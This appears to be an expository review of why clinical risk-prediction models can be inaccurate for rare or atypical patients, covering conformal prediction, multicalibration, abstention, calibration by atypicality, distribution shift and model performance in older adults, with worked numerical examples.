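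The exception for points with positive probability matters in medicine because many features are yes-or-no or recorded in whole numbers. A developer could then build a patient's interval using only other patients with identical features. With split conformal prediction, a finite 90% interval requires at least nine such patients who were not used in training, and a 95% interval requires nineteen. Patients with rare combinations of features are the least likely to have that many matches.

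Hardly anyone believes that blood pressure jumps to 300 in a tiny region around one patient. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the theory, notes that coverage can approach the target at each point as data accumulate if outcomes change smoothly with the features. The theorem therefore shows that any claim of accuracy for a particular patient depends on an assumption about how the outcomes of similar patients are related, not that the model is inaccurate for that patient. Developers can check this assumption when they have data on many similar patients, but they have little to check it with when such patients are rare.

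### Guarantees for groups

A weaker requirement is 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least 3% of the population, however one defines the group. A crude way to achieve this is to give everyone 99.7% intervals. These miss only 0.3% of all patients, so even if every miss fell within one 3% group, that group's miss rate would be 0.3/3, or 10%. But 99.7% intervals are about 1.8 times as wide as 90% intervals when prediction errors follow a bell curve. Barber and colleagues prove that, for continuous features, no method can do substantially better. The requirement is too strong because it includes groups nobody would think of, such as scattered collections of patients who have nothing in common.

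Guarantees become practical once the developer limits which groups they cover. Vovk objects to an overall error rate of 5% that is 10% for men and 0% for women, so he ranks the misses separately within each category. Each category then gets its own guarantee, although even a small category needs enough patients.

Barber and colleagues also consider groups of similar patients. Each group contains everyone within some distance of a given point and makes up at least a share δ of the population. For a new patient, their method finds every such group that contains the patient, calculates how wide an interval each group needs, and uses the widest. They prove that the method comes close to the best intervals of this form when d + 1 is small compared with δn/(log n)², where d is the number of features and n is the number of patients set aside. With eight features, d + 1 is 9. For groups of 3%, δn/(log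 n)² is about 6 with 20,000 patients and 157 with a million, so guarantees for small groups of similar patients can require very large datasets.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a more flexible condition, which it credits to Deng, Gibbs and their colleagues. Let C be 1 if the interval contains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The condition is that

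average of h(x) × (C − 0.90) = 0

for each function h that the developer chooses. If h is 1 for women over 80 and 0 for everyone else, this is 90% coverage for women over 80. But h can also rise gradually with age, so the developer doesn't have to draw a sharp line at 80.

Multicalibration applies the same idea to predicted risks by requiring calibration within many overlapping groups at once, not only in the whole population. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that this is possible for any collection of large groups, with a model only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

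The method is to find a group whose average predicted risk differs from its event rate, shift the group's predictions to close the gap, and repeat. Take the invented model that predicted 20% for everyone, although 3% of the patients had a true risk of 52%. If the developer checks those patients as a group, raising their predictions to 52% lowers the average squared error by 0.03 × 0.32² = 0.003. The error started at 0.16 and can't fall below zero, so if each repair closes a gap of at least five percentage points for at least 3% of patients, the process must end within about 2,100 repairs.

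These repairs improve accuracy both on average and for the small group, which partly answers the complaint that pursuing average accuracy means sacrificing unusual patients. They stop working when a group is too small. In a group of 20 patients with an event rate near one half, the standard error of that rate is 11 percentage points, so the developer could easily adjust the model in the wrong direction. The group must also be identifiable from the recorded features, so the repairs can't target carriers of a mutation nobody has tested for.

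### A correct table and a wrong risk

Even a correct average for a well-chosen group can be wrong for patients within it. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, analyse systems that first estimate the probability of each diagnosis and then look up its risk. In their hypothetical example, a patient with chest discomfort has five possible diagnoses, listed here with the probability of each, followed by its 30-day risk of death or cardiac arrest: stomach or gullet disease (52%, 0.1%); muscle pain (18%, 0.1%); acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart (18%, 15%); a clot in the lung (8%, 10%); and a torn aorta (4%, 50%).

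A system that passes on only the most likely diagnosis implies a risk of 0.1%. Multiplying each diagnosis's probability by its risk and adding the results gives 5.6%, more than fifty times as high. The second calculation is clearly better here, but it gives the patient's true risk only if the diagnosis probabilities are right and the patient's other features don't help predict the outcome once the diagnosis is known.

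That last condition can fail even when every entry in the table is a correct average. Suppose that 90% of patients with acute coronary syndrome have a 12% risk and the other 10%, who are frail, have a 42% risk. The average is 15%, as in the table. For a frail patient with the same diagnosis probabilities, the coronary part of the calculation should be 0.18 × 0.42 rather than 0.18 × 0.15, which raises the total risk from 5.6% to 10.4%. Humpherys and Jones show that this kind of error can outweigh the benefit of using all the probabilities, so the more elaborate calculation may do worse than a well-chosen label.

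A change of clinic can cause a similar error. In another of their hypothetical examples, a model gives a breast image a 70% chance of being "probably benign" and a 30% chance of being in a more suspicious category, which implies a cancer risk of 2.5%. The developer trained the model where those categories occurred in a ratio of 90 to 10. In a clinic where the ratio is 60 to 40, the probabilities for the same image become 28% and 72%, and the cancer risk rises to 4.6%. The patient's reference class therefore also includes the clinic, which the image doesn't show.

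### Declining to predict

A model that can't be accurate for everyone could at least withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. Fard and colleagues propose a system that combines several specialized models. When a patient's atypicality score or the disagreement between the models exceeds a threshold, the system abstains and passes the case to a clinician with an explanation of the uncertainty. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* suggests starting with a simpler rule that requires an effective sample size of at least 10.

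Ten is a low threshold, since it corresponds to a standard error of 8 percentage points for a patient with a 7% risk. The rule's effect also depends heavily on the model. Among Thomassen and colleagues' five heart-attack models, the logistic regression would never abstain, while the random forest would abstain for more than half of the same patients. The rule would also accept precise predictions from a model with the wrong form.

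Letting a model abstain when its confidence is low can narrow or widen the accuracy gap between groups, depending on whether its errors are among its low-confidence predictions. In an invented example, a model is right for 90 of 100 common patients and 60 of 100 unusual ones. It abstains on 14 of the common patients, 6 of whom it would have gotten wrong, so its accuracy on the rest rises to 95%. It abstains on 30 of the unusual patients but would have gotten only 10 of them wrong, so it is right for 40 of the remaining 70, and its accuracy falls to 57%. The gap grows from 30 percentage points to 38.

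If instead the model withholds low-confidence predictions for 50 of the unusual patients, and 35 of those predictions would have been wrong, its accuracy on the others rises to 90% and the gap shrinks to 5 points. But half of the unusual patients now get no prediction, compared with 14% of the common ones.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) tested abstention, in which a model declines to predict when its confidence is low, on five image and text datasets, including one of chest X-rays. Abstaining generally raised average accuracy but often widened the accuracy gaps between groups, and for some groups accuracy fell as the model abstained more. When the researchers first trained models to have similar accuracy across groups, abstaining improved accuracy for every group. This suggests that abstention works best when a model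 already serves each group reasonably well. However, most of the datasets were not medical, and the groups were not defined by having few similar cases in the data.

Passing a case to a clinician helps only if the clinician does better than the model. A doctor can order another test or ask about something missing from the record, which may be what an unusual patient needs. But the doctor may also have seen few similar patients, and Dawid warns that practitioners' confidence in their own judgement can be badly misplaced.

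## Whether error rises as patients become rarer

The four views differ first on a factual question, whether error rises as patients become rarer. If models fail because they were trained on too few similar patients, error should rise as such patients become rarer in the training data. If they fail because information is missing, error should be high wherever that information is missing, even for patients who resemble many others in the data. If they fail because of the averaged objective, error should also rise with rarity, at least for models that are misspecified or heavily regularized. The sceptical view doesn't imply either result.

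### Small test groups

Patients who are rare in the training data are usually rare in the test data too, which makes the model's accuracy on them hard to measure. If a model is right about 16 of 20 unusual patients, its measured accuracy is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 56% to 94%. With 160 right out of 200, the interval is 74% to 85%. Estimating an accuracy of 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 patients. If the group makes up 1% of the population, the test set needs about 25,000 patients to include that many.

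Checking many small groups makes false alarms likely. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% for everyone, and a researcher tests it on 50 groups of 20 patients. The model will probably score 60% or less on one or two of the groups by chance.

Groups can also differ in how hard their cases are. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) dealt with this by giving every group the same mix of cases. They tested five models that answer questions about chest X-rays, using 72 images for each of the 84 combinations of two sexes, three age bands, seven findings and two answers (present or absent). To make this comparison, they had to merge the two oldest age bands and drop pneumonia, because the dataset had only five positive images of men over 80, so the results leave out some of the rarest patients.

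Two of the models detected none of the 432 collapsed lungs, while a third detected 67% of them in the same images. Every finding was equally common in the test, so the failure depended on the diagnosis rather than the rarity of the patient. A simple classifier could still detect collapsed lungs from the two models' internal activity, so at least some of the information was present in the models but not reflected in their answers.

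### Error and atypicality

Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested the relation directly, though mostly on photographs and text. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers in its next-to-last layer. For each class of image, they fitted a normal distribution to the training images' numbers, with a separate centre for each class and the same spread for all. The atypicality of a new image x is then

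a(x) = −(largest value, over all classes y, of log P(x | y))

An image gets a high score if it would be unusual for every class. The formula ignores how common each class is, so a textbook image of a rare disease counts as typical, even though the density of such images would be low because few patients have the disease.

They sorted the test examples into five equal groups by atypicality and measured the calibration error in each. For each group, they divided the predictions into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between average confidence and accuracy across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more predictions.

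| Model and data | Most typical fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Most atypical fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152, photographs in 1,000 classes | 0.029 | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.084 |
| ResNet18, the same photographs | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.054 |
| WideResNet28, small photographs in 10 classes | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.142 |
| RoBERTa, pairs of sentences | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.061 | 0.065 |

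Calibration error rose in every case, though in the third row almost all of the increase came in the last fifth. Scoring atypicality by the average distance to the five nearest training examples gave the same general pattern.

The models' confidence did not fall enough to match their lower accuracy on unusual inputs. Among predictions with similar confidence, those for unusual inputs were less often right. The lower accuracy would do less harm if confidence fell with it.

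A language model, Alpaca-7B, was also less accurate on atypical film reviews when it judged whether reviews were positive. It correctly classified 88.7% of the most typical quarter of reviews and 75.6% of the most atypical quarter. Atypicality here was the negative log of the probability the model gave the whole text. This measure increases with each word, so long reviews tend to score as atypical, and length may explain some of the drop.

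The paper's steepest falls in accuracy were for rare classes, which are rare outcomes rather than atypical inputs. On a set of photographs with very unequal class sizes, accuracy dropped from 71.6% for the most common fifth of classes to 11.3% for the rarest fifth. The test set contained every class equally often but the training set did not, so the model was also tested on a different population from the one it was trained on.

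### Overconfidence in a correct model

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also prove that overconfidence can grow with atypicality even when the fitted model has the same form as the true risk. Their theorem assumes that features follow a standard normal distribution, that the true risk follows a logistic formula, and that the developer fits an ordinary logistic regression. It defines atypicality as half the squared distance from the centre. If the true coefficients are small enough and the sample is large, with the number of features growing in proportion to it, the gap between confidence and accuracy increases as groups become more atypical. The gap is also larger when the sample is smaller.

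The cause is variance. When a model has many features relative to the number of patients used to fit it, the fitted log-odds are too extreme on average. The table shows the effect of log-odds that are 20% too large in magnitude for three hypothetical patients who lie in the same direction from the centre.

| Distance from centre | True risk | Predicted risk | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
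| 1 | 62.2% | 64.6% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 81.8% | 85.8% | 4.1 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.4 |

Overconfidence grows at first, then almost vanishes, because a predicted risk can't be much higher than a true risk that is already near 100%. The theorem excludes the case in the last row by requiring small coefficients, which keep nearly everyone's true risk close to one half. This seriously limits its use in medicine, where patients are often unusual because they have strong risk factors.

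The theorem also proves only that error rises with atypicality, not by how much. With 100 features, a typical member of the most atypical fifth is only about 20% farther from the centre than a typical member of the least atypical fifth.

### Recalibration by atypicality

A common repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the logs of all predicted probabilities by one number, the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to each atypicality group, the more atypical groups needed higher ones. They therefore proposed a formula in which the adjustment varies with atypicality:

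log of new probability = φ(a) × log of old probability + S_y + constant

The multiplier φ(a) is a quadratic function of atypicality, and S_y is a correction for each class y. A developer fits these numbers on patients or images not used for training. Suppose there are two classes with no class corrections, and the model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. If φ is 0.5 for this input, the ratio of 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1, and the probabilities become 75% and 25%.

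For ResNet152, the new method cut the calibration error in the most atypical fifth from 0.084 to 0.026, compared with 0.037 for a single temperature. For ResNet18, a single temperature raised the error in the most typical fifth from 0.017 to 0.031, while the new method gave 0.016. But on small photographs in 100 classes, the new method did slightly worse than a single temperature in the most atypical fifth, with an error of 0.109 against 0.105.

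The only medical test used clinical photographs of skin conditions in nine classes. The researchers compared their method, which did not use skin-tone labels, with two others: a single temperature for all groups and a separate temperature for each skin-tone group. The lowest accuracy for any group was 69% with their method, while the highest for any group with the other two methods was 63%.

This result is weaker evidence about atypicality than it looks. Neither a temperature nor a positive multiplier φ(a) can change accuracy on its own, because neither changes the order of the classes. Any gain in accuracy therefore requires the class corrections, which might have produced most of the gain even without atypicality.

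The researchers also tested conformal prediction, which they used to produce sets of possible labels meant to contain the right one 95% of the time. Two standard methods met this target on average but fell short for atypical images. Setting separate thresholds by atypicality and confidence made the sets contain the right label more often for the groups that had fallen short. The average set shrank from 21.3 labels to 15.6 with one method and grew from 4.2 to 9.1 with the other.

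### A simulation in which distant patients were easier

Fard and colleagues built a simulation to show that a single model fails patients far from the average. They generated 12,400 patients in three large clusters, A to C, and a rare one, D. All patients had two features, x1 and x2. In the large clusters, these features determined the risk, but each outcome had a 3% chance of being flipped. In cluster D, the risk depended only on a third feature, x3, which no other patients had.

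The single model averaged a logistic regression and a random forest, and used only x1 and x2. The researchers tested it on a fifth of the patients and looked separately at the 12% farthest from the centre of the data, as measured by a distance that accounts for the spread and correlation of the features.

| Test patients | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.870 | 79.9% |
| Farthest 12% | 0.903 | 81.9% |
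| Cluster A (6,000 patients in the full data) | 0.815 | 80.0% |
| Cluster B (4,000) | 0.746 | 81.6% |
| Cluster C (2,000) | 0.646 | 82.8% |
| Cluster D (400) | 0.518 | 46.3% |

The single model did better for distant patients than for patients in general. Fard and colleagues emphasize that their system of several cooperating models did even better, with an AUC of 0.937 for the farthest 12%. But when they removed the specialist model that could use x3, the AUC fell to 0.903, the same as the single model's.

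The formula for the large clusters explains why distance helped:

log-odds = 0.8 + 1.2 × x1 − 0.9 × x2 + 0.35 × x1 × x2

At the centre of the data, where x1 is about 0 and x2 about 0.56, the risk is 56%, and no model could do much better than guess. At x1 = 3 and x2 = 0, the risk is 96% after allowing for the flipped outcomes, so the noise, p(1 − p), falls from 0.25 to 0.04. A patient far from the centre is easy to classify if their risk is also far from the decision threshold, which was 50% here.

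Most of cluster D is also in the farthest 12%. Judging from the clusters' positions, D makes up roughly a quarter of that group. If so, the single model was right about more than 90% of the other patients in that group, compared with 80% of patients overall.

The problem in cluster D was different, because x3 was independent of x1 and x2 and symmetric around zero. Given only x1 and x2, every patient in D had a risk of 50%, so no model could achieve an AUC above about 0.5, whatever the sample size. Knowing x3 would cut the average noise from 0.25 to about 0.10.

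D was also not the sparsest part of the feature space. Its patients sit close together, and the training data are about fifteen times as dense at its centre as at three standard deviations from the centre of cluster A, on the side away from the other clusters. The single model did well in places with fewer patients but failed in D, where it lacked a measurement.

Looking only at AUC could still mislead a reader, because AUC falls steadily from the largest cluster to the smallest even though accuracy rises from A to C. The fall in AUC across the large clusters has little to do with their size. Patients in C are harder to rank than patients in A because their true risks are more similar. The standard deviation of the log-odds is about 1.0 in C and 1.8 in A.

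The simulation also doesn't show that predictions for distant patients are reliable. The logistic regression had almost exactly the right form for the large clusters, so extrapolating it to distant patients didn't reduce its accuracy. A misspecified model could still fail for them.

### Small groups that models predicted well

Some small groups of real patients get good predictions. In the Boston intensive-care study, for example, Hispanic patients had the lowest error although they were only about 3% of the data.

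Feng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards machine learning fairness in classifying multicategory causes of deaths*, used gene activity to predict four outcomes for cancer patients: alive or dead, with or without progression of the disease. Most of their five models tended to perform worse for the largest groups. Of 589 patients with colorectal cancer, 64 were Black and 283 White. All five models had their highest precision (the share of predictions of an outcome that are right) and recall (the share of patients with an outcome whom the model identifies) for the Black patients, though not their highest accuracy. In lung cancer, four of the five models also had their highest accuracy for the two smallest racial groups.

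The patient groups are too small to support firm conclusions. If a fifth of the colorectal patients are held out for testing, the test set would include only about 13 Black patients, spread over four outcomes. Some of the "largest" groups are only slightly larger than the others, such as 310 men compared with 279 women. Because 69% of the colorectal patients were alive without progression, a group with a larger share of such patients can have higher accuracy even if the model is no better at distinguishing between its patients' outcomes.

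In *Early and fair COVID-19 outcome risk assessment using robust feature selection*, Giuste, He and colleagues (2023) predicted death or the need for a ventilator among 17,806 patients in Atlanta. The AUC was highest for Asian patients and for those with no recorded race, two groups the paper describes as minimally represented in its data. But patients with no recorded race were not rare, since they made up 24.5% of the data. Asian patients were rare, but only 35 of the 506 had a severe outcome, which leaves about seven in the test set. With seven events, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.08.

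The two studies refute the claim that smaller groups always get worse predictions, but they can't show whether error rises in sparse regions, because neither measured density. Both compared groups defined by a label, and such groups overlap only partly with sparse regions. To reduce noise, Giuste and colleagues also removed 11 features present in fewer than 1% of patients. That step may be sensible, but it removes some of the information that distinguishes unusual patients, because a person with a rare condition then looks the same as someone without it.

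### Patients from a different population

Performance fell most clearly when models were used outside the setting where they were built. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of medical AI systems that had reached clinical use. Accuracy averaged 82.9% in the country or city where the model was built and 74.1% elsewhere.

The two averages come from different studies of different diseases, so they don't follow the same models from one setting to another, and the cases in the second setting might have been harder. Clinicians in the review judged the same cases as the models, which allows a rough check. Their accuracy was 77.3% in the first setting and 76.3% in the second, while the models went from 5.6 points more accurate than the clinicians to 2.2 points less accurate. Harder cases alone would not easily explain that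 change, although the 2.2-point deficit was not statistically significant.

This concerns a change of population, which is a different problem from low density. At a new hospital, a different scanner or way of recording diagnoses can change how features relate to the outcome for every patient, including the most typical. The review doesn't separate the two problems, which can overlap because a new population may include many people of a kind that was rare in the old one.

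The review found lower accuracy for minority groups, such as 79.7% for Black and multiracial patients compared with 82.0% for White and Asian patients, but the differences were not significant. This is poor evidence that accuracy is equal, because there were so few studies of some groups. When a study did not report race, the reviewers inferred it from the country, so the comparison is partly between countries.

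Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes MIT computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the model that performs best on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The 6% refers to sketches of everyday objects, and the 75% to chest X-rays.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the underlying paper, supports a narrower statement. The researchers trained 1,800 models on X-rays from four datasets and tested them on a fifth. Models that were more accurate on the original data were generally more accurate on the new data too, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for a subset of the new images in which this relation reversed, and found one containing 55,000 of the 71,433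 images, with a correlation of −0.60.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Two models are tested on 100 new patients, who fall into groups of 77 and 23. The model that was better at the first hospital is right about 56 patients in the larger group and 22 in the smaller one, or 78 in all. The other model is right about 58 and 12, or 70 in all. The first model is better overall but slightly worse on the larger group, which makes up 77% of the patients. A negative correlation shows that better models tended to do worse on the subset. It doesn't show how much worse they did, or that the best model came last.

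Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset with one collection of models and checked it on others, and random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, so the search alone does not explain the reversal. They attribute it to spurious correlations, which are patterns that improve predictions at one hospital and worsen them at another.

Rarity can't explain a subset that contains three-quarters of the images. The researchers also selected the new examples farthest from the training data, which amounts to ranking them by atypicality. Across their datasets, those examples often showed the usual positive correlation, sometimes more strongly than random examples did. This method consistently missed the reversals that the search had found, so a hospital that checked only its most unusual patients could miss this kind of failure.

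## Older adults

Fard and colleagues count older adults among the patients at the margins of medical data, and cite "sepsis models underperforming in older adults" as an example of a clinical failure. But older people are rare only in some datasets, and if a model does badly for them in datasets where they are the majority, scarcity can't be the whole reason.

### Where older adults are scarce

The share of older people varies widely between chest X-ray collections. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) compares patients' ages in images selected from three public collections. People over 65 made up 11.9% of the selection from ChestX-ray14, which comes from Maryland, 32.3% from CheXpert in California and 62.6% from PadChest in Spain. In PadChest, patients under 40 were the rare group, at 6.3%. The selections included only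 the view that hospitals usually take with the patient standing, so they probably left out some of the frailest people. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) uses a cutoff of age 60 instead and reports a share of 23.58% for ChestX-ray14, with women of that age at 9.41%.

Older adults are common in hospital records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) studied 198,494 visits to the nine Mass General Brigham hospitals, and the patient was 71 or older in a quarter of them. The 44,815 patients in *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance* (Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) had a median age of 68, and a quarter were at least 79. Hsieh and colleagues trained separate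 versions of their model on only men, women, White patients or non-White patients to see whether imbalanced training data did harm. They did not run the equivalent experiment for age, which would have shown directly how a shortage of older patients affects the model.

The shortage of older adults is clearer in the research cohorts behind cardiovascular risk calculators. According to *Beyond SCORE2*, a review of European risk models, researchers built SCORE2, for ages 40 to 69, from data on 677,684 participants, and SCORE2-OP, for ages 70 to 89, from data on 28,503. The main American calculator, the Pooled Cohort Equations, covers ages up to 79, but *Managing Hypercholesterolemia in Adults Older Than 75 years* notes that the calculator's data include few adults above 70, most of them from a single study.

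### Why age changes the error and the AUC

Suppose half of a population's patients are 50 years old with a 2% risk of death, and half are 80 with a 40% risk. A model that uses only age would predict each group's risk exactly.

| | Aged 50 | Aged 80 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and predicted risk | 2% | 40% | 21% on average |
| Average squared error | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.79 |

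The squared error is about twelve times as high for the older patients, although the two groups are equally common. All of this error is noise, p(1 − p), and only new information about the patients could reduce it.

The AUC is misleading in a different way, because it depends on how much the patients' ages vary. In the whole population, 95% of the patients who die are 80 and 62% of the survivors are 50, so ranking people by age works well. Within either age group, everyone has the same predicted risk, so the model can't rank them and its AUC is 0.5. Real models use other features too, so their AUC won't fall that far within an age band, but it will usually fall if age is a strong predictor. A lower AUC among people over 80 than in the whole population is therefore weak evidence that a model works badly for them.

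Several datasets show this effect or a similar one. *Prediction of individual lifetime cardiovascular risk and potential treatment benefit* tests a model called LIFE-CVD2 on 1,657,707 people in eight European cohorts. Its C-index, a version of the AUC for events that happen over time, was lower in the cohorts that lacked part of the age range. In *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), researchers erased information about age and sex from the internal representations of chest X-ray models. Patients with an enlarged heart were 50.9 years old on average, and those without the findings under study were 46.3. Erasing the information lowered the AUC, but most of the loss disappeared when the researchers compared age-matched patients.

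The width of the age bands also affects comparisons of accuracy. *Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease* cites a 2022 study by Elias and colleagues, who used electrocardiograms to detect heart valve disease in 77,163 patients. The AUC was 0.81 for ages 18 to 60 and 0.73 for ages 81 and over. The review presents this difference as bias against older adults, which may be right, but the younger band spans more than four decades. If a model can estimate age from an electrocardiogram, that estimate improves its predictions much more in the younger band than among people who are all over 80. A fairer comparison would match each patient who has the disease with someone of the same age who doesn't, and would also check calibration in each band.

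### Sepsis alerts

Fard and colleagues cite three papers for the sentence that mentions sepsis models. One is about GPT-5, another is about racial bias in pulse oximeters, and the third presents a chart for predicting deaths among elderly patients with severe pneumonia. None of the titles mentions a comparison of sepsis alerts between older and younger patients.

The Epic Sepsis Model is an alert used in hundreds of American hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated its second version on 227,091 visits in four health systems, where its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The patients who developed sepsis had a median age of 65, so older patients are typical sepsis cases for this model. Wong and colleagues also compared the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance closely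 followed each group's sepsis rate, and they found no major departure from that pattern at any age.

The AUC may still have differed by age. The two health systems with the most sepsis had AUCs of 0.82 and 0.85, while the two with the least had 0.90 and 0.92. Sepsis is more common in older patients, so their AUC will be lower if age groups follow the same pattern. Dutta and colleagues found such a pattern when they tested the same model by triage level. From the least urgent patients to the most urgent, the sepsis rate rose from 0.1% to 18.2% and the AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.74. Yet the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alerts that are correct, rose from 0.04 to 0.34. The model looks worse for the most urgent patients on the first measure and better on the second, but both depend on the mix of patients as well as on the model. Restricting the test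 to patients admitted from the emergency department also lowered the AUC, from 0.89 for all visits to 0.75, because it removed the easy comparisons between very sick people and those who soon went home.

The evidence from other sepsis models is mixed. The model in *Development and internal validation of a prediction model for early identification* predicts kidney injury in patients with sepsis from eight blood results. Its AUC was 0.821 (95% interval 0.790 to 0.852) for patients over 55 and 0.865 (0.836 to 0.894) for the rest, and the interaction with age was not significant. In *Quick sequential organ failure assessment score combined with other sepsis-related risk factors*, a short bedside score called qSOFA predicted death in hospital poorly among patients under 70, with an AUC of 0.579 (0.483 to 0.675). Adding age barely helped, but adding blood lactate raised the AUC to 0.718 (0.620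 to 0.816), so much of the problem was a missing measurement. *Analysis and implications of validation results* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a sepsis alert designed for people aged 60 and over, but a study without younger patients can't show whether the alert is less accurate for older ones.

The general claim about sepsis models therefore lacks good support, and the audit of the Epic model shows no sign that age worsens performance beyond the effect of a higher sepsis rate. Older adults could still be harder to diagnose if their symptoms are less typical. In an invented example, 5% of patients at every age have sepsis, and fever occurs in 10% of patients without it. Fever occurs in 80% of younger patients with sepsis but only 40% of older ones. A patient without fever then has a 1.2% risk of sepsis if young and a 3.4% risk if old. A model that treats fever the same way at every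 age, and was trained mostly on younger patients, will estimate the older patient's risk at close to 1.2%. The developer can remove this bias by letting the effect of fever depend on age. But even the corrected model has an AUC of only 0.65 for older patients, compared with 0.85 for younger ones, because fever is less useful for distinguishing older patients with sepsis from those without it. The developer can close the remaining gap only by finding a more informative measurement.

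### Chest X-rays and CT scans

Rafferty and Rajan report the clearest gaps between age groups. They trained a neural network on each image collection to recognize six categories, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and no finding, then averaged the six AUCs. The table shows each age group's share of the images and its average AUC.

| Collection | Under 40 | 40 to 64 | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
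| ChestX-ray14 | 31.8%, 0.851 | 56.3%, 0.938 | 11.9%, 0.612 |
| CheXpert | 19.1%, 0.597 | 48.6%, 0.883 | 32.3%, 0.746 |
| PadChest | 6.3%, 0.682 | 31.1%, 0.966 | 62.6%, 0.824 |

Rafferty and Rajan conclude that performance closely follows representation. ChestX-ray14 fits this conclusion, since people over 65 were the rarest group and had the worst performance. PadChest doesn't, because people over 65 were twice as common as those aged 40 to 64 and still had a much lower AUC. The AUC gap between these two groups was 0.33 in ChestX-ray14 and 0.14 in both PadChest and CheXpert, although the share of people over 65 was nearly twice as high in PadChest as in CheXpert. The difference in the number of images from people over 65, about 3,700 in ChestX-ray14 and 4,600 in CheXpert, is also too small to easily explain such different gaps.

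Some of the differences may be due to chance, and Rafferty and Rajan give no confidence intervals. They tested on a tenth of each collection. For ChestX-ray14, that is about 370 images of people over 65, perhaps seven of them with pneumonia. PadChest had only 48 cases of collapsed lung, so the test images of older patients would include about three, yet this finding counts for a sixth of the average AUC. An error of 0.3 in its AUC would shift the average by 0.05, which could explain part of the PadChest gap but probably not all.

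The labels are another source of error. Software extracted the CheXpert diagnoses from written reports, and two radiologists who reviewed 120 images agreed with only about half of those diagnoses. An older patient's report may be harder for the software to interpret if it lists several old and new problems, but the review didn't break down results by age.

For ChestX-ray14 patients over 65, the model's average specificity was 0.103, so it raised a false alarm in about nine of ten cases where a finding was absent. Rafferty and Rajan had chosen one threshold per finding for all ages. Specificity was also low for patients under 40 (0.209), but the model ranked them fairly well (AUC 0.851), so different thresholds could remove many of their false alarms. Different thresholds would help the older patients much less, because the model ranked them less well (AUC 0.612).

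Other imaging models don't show this disadvantage. *Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays* reports similar performance across age groups. *BenchX* (2026) compares models that find cancer on CT scans, and the hardest group was patients aged 20 or younger. In that group, many models had an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 33.3% or less, and several scored zero.

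### Models that did as well or better for older patients

Models often work better for older patients than for younger ones when the disease mainly affects old people. *Postdevelopment Performance and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiogram* tests a model that detects cardiac amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart. The AUC was between 0.77 and 0.88 in most age and sex groups. The exceptions were groups of men under 50, in whom the disease was so rare that the results mean little. For men in their forties, the AUC was 0.72, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.97. *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence* describes a model for predicting heart failure within ten years that performed about as well in a significantly older group as in the group used to develop it.

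*Predicting mortality in critically ill patients* found that the AUC for predicting deaths in intensive care rose with age, from 0.82 (0.77 to 0.87) for patients under 50 to 0.85 (0.81 to 0.89) for those aged 50 to 65 and 0.88 (0.85 to 0.91) for those over 65. The intervals for the youngest and oldest groups overlap slightly. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too close to the average, was between 0.97 and 1.01 in every group.

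The same researchers found that SOFA, a standard score of organ failure, was more strongly associated with death in older patients. This could explain the higher AUC, since the score would separate survivors from non-survivors more clearly in that group. Another model that gave the score the same weight at every age would be biased, because it would understate how much an older patient's risk of death rises as organ failure worsens.

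A simpler score for patients with COVID-19, based on blood pressure, heart rate and responsiveness, did about equally well in both age groups. *Reverse shock index multiplied by simplified motor score* reports AUCs for predicting death of 0.849 (0.788 to 0.910) in patients aged 65 and over and 0.835 (0.639 to 0.999) in those under 65, though the estimate for the younger group is less certain.

### The very old

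Variance is the most plausible explanation for large errors in very old patients, as in the earlier example of a 95-year-old whose blood pressure a model must predict from data on younger people. It can also affect predictions for a 70-year-old with a rare combination of illnesses, whose age alone would not reveal the problem. Few evaluations include enough patients like these to measure the variance.

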